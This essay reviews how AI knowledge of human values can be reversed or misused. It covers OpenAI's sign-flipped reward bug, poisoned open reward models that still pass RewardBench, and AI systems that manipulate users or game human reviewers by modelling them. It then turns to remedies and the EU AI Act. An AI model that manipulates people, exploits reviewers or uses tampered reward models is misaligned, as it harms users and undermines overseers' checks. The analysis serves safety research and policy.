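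OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug, introduced when the team reorganised some of its code, that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. In effect, training favoured fluent text with the lowest possible score.

The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output". Suppose the reward model had given a cheerful continuation 3, a gloomy one −1 and an explicit one −6. With the signs reversed, these scores become −3, 1 and 6. The model therefore produced what raters had been told to reject most strongly, rather than gloomy writing, the natural opposite of the task. Without the learned reward, GPT-2 would have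 had no such target.

The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI suggested giving raters something like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt a production line, which implies that the raters could see what was going wrong during training but had no way to intervene. If their ratings were still feeding into the reward model, each low score they gave to an explicit passage would have increased the reversed reward for such text.

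### How likely is a reversal, and would anyone notice?

The OpenAI case makes accidental reversals harder to dismiss. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* reconsiders, in light of that case, the view that worst-case scenarios are a form of Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by pointing to a tiny chance of an enormous harm. But we can't estimate how often such reversals happen from one incident, because nobody knows how many training runs have avoided or caught a similar mistake. The stakes were also much lower than in those scenarios, since GPT-2 could only write text and the team could discard the model in the morning.

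Simple precautions would prevent the most obvious errors. Tomasik notes that error-correcting memory can handle Yudkowsky's example of a cosmic ray that flips a single bit. Separate teams could also specify the goal independently and check that their versions agree. Anyone who tested the model would easily spot a complete reversal during training, because the model would produce only the worst possible text. A reversal could cause a catastrophe only if it happened after testing or in a system able to hide it, and if the system had enough power to act before anyone could shut it down.

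Modern training also has fewer places where one minus sign could reverse everything. Developers now combine several reward signals, and if one has an error, the others might dilute it. The finished model has no single line of code that contains its values. Yudkowsky and Tomasik imagined an AI that pursues one explicit goal without limit, which today's language models do not closely resemble.

Partial reversals are a more realistic concern, and they are harder to detect. Puri and Prakash ran their corrupted reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard test. Training on harmful advice lowered the Llama model's score from 83.8% to 79.0% in the financial version and 78.5% in the medical one, both still slightly above the unaltered Qwen model's 77.9%. A developer choosing between them by overall score would have picked a reward model that preferred harmful advice. Its safety score also fell, from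 96.3% to 89.8% in one version and 85.3% in the other, but a developer who had never seen the original model would not have known about the drop. Reading 20 pairs of advice would have exposed the problem, since the model would have chosen wrongly in about 17 or more of them.

Reversing a reward model on purpose is also easier than doing so by accident. Developers routinely download open reward models, and Puri and Prakash warn that an attacker could tamper with one before others use it. In another field, a company that made drug discovery software tested it by having it search for toxic molecules. Within six hours, the software had generated one of the most potent chemical weapons known, along with many candidates it predicted would be deadlier. The software did not model human values, but the model of harm that the company had built for a good purpose worked just as well for finding weapons.

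Most attackers want money or power and have no reason to cause the greatest possible suffering. They would be more likely to exploit part of an AI's knowledge, for example by making it recommend bad investments, than to reverse all of it. The worst-case argument therefore depends on rare errors and rare motives, and the evidence of tampering mainly supports concern about ordinary harm.

### Does any capable AI have this knowledge anyway?

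By 2020 GPT-3 had learned a lot about human values from its training text, and keeping such knowledge out of a general language model would take considerable effort. Tomasik also expects that a highly capable AI would eventually work out what people intended. If so, declining to teach an AI about values would not keep it ignorant of them for long.

This doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's argument, because he is mainly concerned with what an AI's goal refers to. An AI may know from its reading that people dread torture and still have the goal of making paperclips. Reversing that goal would not make it aim to torture people. He accepts that any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a few changes away from one that could destroy it, and that developers have to manage this by preventing errors. Fates worse than death are a much narrower set of outcomes, so he thinks developers can stay well away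 from them.

In language models, though, the boundary between knowledge and goals is hard to locate. A reward model built from a language model can draw on whatever that model has learned about harm. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a small amount of training can change how a model uses this knowledge. Yudkowsky could clearly separate knowledge from goals in an AI with an explicit goal, but that separation may therefore give much less protection in the systems developers actually build.

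An AI that doesn't know human values can also be dangerous. The Outcome Pump would throw the man's mother from the building because its instructions didn't distinguish a living woman from a dead one. An AI that can't recognise what people hate may cause it by accident, and can't warn anyone that a plan would lead to it.

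## How can knowledge of human values be used with less risk?

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping knowledge of people out of systems that don't need it, and by not rewarding other systems for changing what people want. Both measures have drawbacks, and neither solves the basic problem that explaining people's values to them can change those values.

An assistant that describes a person's values can change what that person wants by choosing which true facts to mention. Suppose it has read five years of a woman's messages and tells her that she puts work before friendship, citing all the dinners she cancelled. She is dismayed and starts seeing more of her friends. If it had instead described the month she spent nursing a sick friend, she might have felt content and accepted a promotion.

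### Where does explanation become manipulation?

In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Stuart Armstrong argues that separating explanation from manipulation requires drawing on human values. Even a friendly AI has reasons to influence people, because its goals include their happiness and often require them to act. To explain something to a person who knows less, it has to simplify, leave out details and stress the points that will help. A skilled manipulator does the same and need not say anything false.

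Armstrong thinks the only difference left is whether the person understands the situation better afterwards. But understanding is hard to measure, and a developer who rewards an AI for improving it is rewarding the AI for producing a particular state of mind in the person.

Better understanding may not rule out manipulation either. One commenter on the essay gives an example that works like a choice between two slot machines. The player overestimates both:

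| Machine | Her first estimate of the return per play | True average | Her estimate after the AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The gambler starts on B, the better machine. The AI then shows her many accurate results from B and none from A. Her beliefs are now closer to the truth, but she switches to A and earns about 0.17 less per play. The commenter would call this manipulation if the AI did it on purpose. A gambler would notice the mistake after enough plays on A, but a patient choosing between two operations might not be able to choose again.

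Another objection is that teachers measure understanding all the time, and few people call teaching manipulation. Armstrong replies that some religious groups do see secular schooling as indoctrination. He thinks people who understand more tend to become more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He mostly welcomes this, but understands why people with different values object. He therefore claims only that telling explanation from manipulation requires some human values, though not a complete account of them, and developers can still ban extreme practices.

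Specifying what an AI is allowed to do may be easier than listing every forbidden kind of influence. There is a precedent in computer security, where a system that blocks everything except approved programs is typically safer than one that allows everything except known threats. An AI might, for example, be allowed to share the facts with the highest value of information, which is how much a fact is expected to improve a person's decision. Suppose a patient thinks an operation is equally likely to help him, which is worth 10, or harm him, which is worth −6, while refusing it is worth 0. The operation is worth 2 on average, so he would have it. If a test could show the result in advance, he would have the operation only when it would help, and his average would rise to 5. The test is therefore worth 5 − 2 = 3 to him.

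This rule is more precise than a ban on manipulation, but it still depends on the patient's values, which determine the 10 and the −6. If the AI calculates the value of information from a person's own beliefs, the result can never be negative, so the rule would not have stopped it from showing the gambler one-sided results. Armstrong accepts that explanation can be defined, but isn't confident that anyone can define explanation without manipulation. Permitted explanations are most practical where people already agree on the relevant facts, such as the risks of a standard operation. Even there, an assistant that can only read out an approved leaflet can't clear up whatever confuses a particular patient.

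*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews other ways to distinguish good counsel from manipulation, but finds none that would work for designing a future AI with motives loosely modelled on human ones.

| Proposed test | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Would the person want something different if the AI had done nothing? | Plain facts can also change what people want |
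| Is the AI moving the person towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection? | Nobody knows how to train an AI to aim for this |
| Is the AI indifferent to what the person ends up wanting? | A good explainer has to care what the listener ends up believing, and beliefs affect wants |
| Is the AI's effect on the person small? | Good advice can change a life as much as bad advice |
| Would people judge this kind of influence to be good? | The AI could gradually change how people judge |

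The essay takes no position on language models, but the last test may suit them better than the others because they have learned from text how people talk about guilt trips, sales tricks and honest advice. A model could use this knowledge to recognise many ordinary cases without a formal definition, although training on approval could still weaken its judgement.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

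Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They note that someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can manipulate you by mentioning real crashes. Imagine that a railway company's chatbot does this to a nervous traveller:

| Feature | Meaning | The railway chatbot |
|---|---|---|
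| Incentive | The system's training rewards it for changing people | It earned a reward for every ticket sold |
| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning to have this effect | It mentions crashes to travellers who seem nervous |
| Covertness | The person doesn't realise how the system is influencing them | He thinks it is giving him general safety advice |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | The slower train makes him miss his sister's wedding |

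A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so can increase its reward. It may not act on that incentive, because training may never have produced a tactic that works. A system can also manipulate people without this incentive, for example by imitating manipulative passages in its training text.

Carroll and colleagues define intent as a pattern of behaviour that looks like planning, whether or not the system has anything like a mind. One possible test is to change the circumstances. If the chatbot were talking to an airline pilot who wasn't afraid of crashes, and switched to stories about lost luggage, it would seem to be planning. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but a definition that ignored it could count a single accident as manipulation.

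Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion. In Carroll and colleagues' account, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. However, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that a person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it, which many would call manipulation. Covertness is also hard to measure by asking people, because they may not know how the system works, or may say yes simply because the question suggests it.

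Judging harm requires deciding what would have happened otherwise. For a video recommender, the alternative could be random videos, a competitor's app or no app at all. People's views also change without any recommender, and not always for the better. Even in a simple case, people may disagree about what counts as harm. Many more people register as organ donors when registration is the default, partly because changing a default takes effort. Some see this as a beneficial nudge, while others object that it bypasses people's judgement.

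If a stricter definition counted all intentional influence as manipulation, a tutoring program would be manipulative when it chose the order of maths exercises to help students learn, even if the students had asked it to.

These features help more with choosing remedies than with writing a definition. The railway company could stop rewarding ticket sales even if nobody can prove intent. It could also tell travellers what the chatbot is trying to sell, even if nobody agrees on what counts as harm.

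### Removing the reward for changing people

A developer can let a system keep its knowledge of people but stop it from planning to change them. Carroll and colleagues describe one method in which the system plans as if its actions had no effect on certain aspects of a person, such as their tastes.

Maya's video app chose the angry clips because it predicted that watching the first would make her rate the second much higher. If the app has to assume that her tastes stay the same, it predicts only 8 points from two clips and 12 from two documentaries, so it picks the documentaries.

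This method deals directly with the cause of the problem, but it also blocks welcome changes. If the clips were piano lessons that Maya would come to love, the app would never offer them. The method also doesn't prevent accidental influence. If she had liked the first clip slightly more than a documentary from the start, the app would have chosen it for that reason alone, and her tastes would still have changed.

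A company can also reintroduce the incentive without noticing. Suppose it trains ten versions of the app, none of which plans to change its users, and keeps the version that earns the most over a year. That version may earn the most because it happens to make people crave angry clips. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning can favour manipulative strategies in this way. Developers therefore have to apply the same restriction when they choose between versions, which may reduce revenue.

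### Building systems that know little about people

A system can't exploit knowledge it doesn't have. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urge researchers to put more effort into AI systems that work without modelling people's values, thinking or behaviour.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that people can check an AI's work more reliably when the AI knows less about people. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network and human reviewers approve the plan. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. The reviewers' approval is weaker evidence if the AI also knows what impresses them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

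As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved plans are good. If the AI's knowledge of reviewers raises the approval rate for bad plans to 60%, only 60% of the approved plans are good. Wen and colleagues saw a similar change when training on people's judgements led evaluators to accept more wrong answers. But knowing about people might also help the AI write better plans. If 80% of its plans were good, 86% of the approved ones would be good, even if reviewers still approved 60% of the bad ones.

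Even if an AI has no model of people, the reviewers' check isn't completely independent. Each time the reviewers reject a plan and the developers adjust the AI, their changes favour versions that get past the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from an AI that can predict the reviewers' reactions.

They also argue that a system with an accurate model of people needs only a small change to start manipulating them, so a bug is more likely to cause manipulation. A more speculative concern is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

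Leaving out human models makes an AI less useful, because most useful work involves people. A transport planner needs to know how far passengers will walk and when they travel. An AI that only proves theorems needs much less of this knowledge, but someone still has to turn the theorems into something that improves people's lives. Leaving out human models may also limit oversight, because an AI that people supervise closely is likely to learn about its supervisors.

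The strongest objection is that general training teaches an AI about people anyway, since language models learn from human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise the problem, and expect that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Following their advice would mean giving up the training that makes chatbots useful. The advice is still practical for specialised systems, such as those that design computer chips, because developers can leave out conversations and personal data with little loss.

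### Keeping models of people for safety tests

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) suggests that an independent safety institution could use detailed models of people to simulate users and test how an AI treats them. The institution would need to keep the models secret, because developers who had them could train an AI to pass the tests without making it safer in general.

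Such tests might catch a chatbot that harms only a few vulnerable users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained. A tester with good models could make half the simulated users vulnerable and vary the cues that reveal their vulnerability, so the developer would not know which cues to train against.

Keeping models of people secret has a drawback, because they are useful for more than testing. Critch and Krueger describe an intern who sees a doctor prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. The intern can respond sensibly only if he realises that the doctor doesn't know about the allergy. An AI assistant that couldn't infer people's beliefs would miss this. But the same ability could help an AI work out what would make someone believe something false. An AI could also use its knowledge of people's preferences to please them for a while, then exploit their trust. Critch and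 Krueger therefore want developers to use preference learning mainly, or only, in systems designed to act on the preferences they learn.

Secret tests also have practical weaknesses. A developer that submits many versions of a model can learn about the test from the results, so the institution would have to limit the number of attempts or reveal little about each failure. It would also have to protect a collection of models that a manipulator would want to steal. The simulated users may also not be realistic enough. Peng and colleagues' digital twins gave less varied answers than real people, and an overly uniform test population could leave out the people most at risk.

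Complete secrecy is probably no longer possible, since companies such as Simile already develop simulations of people. But an institution could keep its particular test users private, just as an examiner can keep the questions secret even when everyone has the textbook. This would preserve much of the benefit.

### Limiting and correcting personal profiles

A service can know a lot about people in general while keeping little information about any one of them. This makes it harder to pick out vulnerable people as targets, and limits the damage if someone steals the data. Keeping less personal information probably does less to prevent persuasion in a single conversation, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation adds little.

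Deleting a fact about someone doesn't stop a system from inferring it again. Franklin and colleagues cite research showing that online likes, phone use and musical tastes can reveal personality. Suppose that 10% of users are highly suggestible, and that each of three independent habits is three times as common among them as among other users. Someone with all three habits has a 75% chance of being highly suggestible, even if the service has never recorded that trait. Effective limits have to cover what a system infers as well as what it stores. Franklin and colleagues argue that the law should protect a person's whole psychological profile, because any list of protected traits would soon be out of date.

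A service could also avoid inferring people's weaknesses, in keeping with Gorman and Armstrong's advice to teach an AI people's values directly. But it then couldn't recognise a compulsive gambler and stop showing him betting offers. A compromise is to personalise only low-risk features such as layout, as Movva and colleagues did, and ask people before using anything more sensitive.

Letting people see and correct their profiles makes a system's influence less covert and lets them fix mistakes. Experiments have already used editable profiles, although people sometimes preferred summaries that predicted their choices no better than others. A profile can also influence the person who reads it, as the assistant's account of the woman's friendships could. One commenter on Armstrong's essay observes that even asking people about their preferences can be hard to separate from manipulation, since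 a question can draw attention to one side of a person and away from another.

Platforms can also ask people how they want to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and consider the answer when choosing what to show them. It could later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The earlier answer is the better safeguard, because a system that has changed someone's tastes may also have changed what they approve of. However, a company that earns money from attention has a reason to avoid asking or to ignore the answer.

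### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm.

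The European Commission adopted guidelines on these bans on 4 February 2025. The guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). The table gives some of their examples. The one on personalised adverts comes from Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and Future of Privacy Forum reports the rest.

| System | Position under the guidelines |
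|---|---|
| A toy that keeps children playing by setting increasingly risky challenges | Prohibited |
| A therapy chatbot that gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products | Prohibited |
| An algorithm that targets poor neighbourhoods with adverts for predatory loans | Prohibited |
| Adverts that match a user's preferences | Allowed if they don't use manipulative or deceptive techniques or exploit vulnerabilities |
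| A music service that detects moods and suggests matching songs, but limits depressing ones | Allowed |
| A chatbot that gives false information by mistake, after its provider has warned users that this can happen | Not prohibited as deception |

The law differs usefully from Carroll and colleagues' criteria. It doesn't require proof that anyone intended to manipulate, which avoids the problem of measuring an AI's intent. It also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a guilt trip could qualify. But its requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The ban probably wouldn't cover the railway chatbot if its only effect was that a traveller missed a wedding.

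Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), under the guidelines the system should explain its objectives and how it works. Another law firm, Wiggin, lists the user's consent as a relevant factor. The version of Gemini that Akbulut and colleagues gave a hidden goal would not meet the guidelines' standard of openness, even when it used no manipulative tactics. A political chatbot with a hidden goal might still fall outside the ban, because it is hard to show that changing someone's opinion caused them significant harm.

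The list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) is also narrow. It does not include loneliness, so a fraudster's chatbot would not violate that provision merely by exploiting a widow's longing for company. But Article 5(1)(a) can cover people outside the listed groups, so it might still apply if the chatbot deceived her and took her savings.

Franklin and colleagues criticised a 2023 draft of the Act for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. An AI might change someone's preferences now, and the harm might appear only years later. The final text still refers to behaviour, although under the guidelines the ban on subliminal techniques also covers techniques that affect how people form values and opinions. This helps, but it is only guidance, and a court would still have to link a gradual change in someone's values to a particular system and a particular harm.

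Personalisation makes such cases harder to prove. Courts often ask how a reasonable or average consumer would react to an advert, but a message written for one person at one moment may have no effect on anyone else. Carroll and colleagues also report the concern that companies may produce too many versions of an advert to monitor them all or retrieve them later.

The Act changed in 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that, from 2 December 2026, Article 5 also prohibits certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. These new bans don't concern influence on people's decisions. Companies that break any Article 5 ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

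Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also imposed transparency duties, including rules on telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on these duties, published in November, list "manipulation at scale" among the risks they should reduce. But a label doesn't show whether a claim is true, and fraudsters are the least likely to use one. It also doesn't show what information a chatbot has about the user or what it is steering the user to do. Those details would be more helpful to someone trying to resist its influence.

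### Codes of practice and company thresholds

The ban in Article 5 applies to particular systems and uses, whereas a general-purpose model can end up in thousands of products. The EU's code of practice for the developers of such models treats harmful manipulation as one of the large-scale risks they should manage. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The team that measures user satisfaction may see a more flattering model as an improvement, so someone outside that team needs the authority to object.

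In 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks, while OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks. Companies can revise these frameworks whenever they choose, so the frameworks don't give the public the lasting protection of a law.

A threshold can make a company test for manipulation before it releases a model, but how well this protects people depends on what the test measures. A test of average persuasion would have detected the strong effects Hackenburg and colleagues found, although many came from conversations full of information. The same test could miss a model that treats most people well and exploits a few. To detect both widespread persuasion and the exploitation of a few users, a developer would have to measure how many people the model persuades, whether its claims are true, and how it treats the users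 who are easiest to harm.
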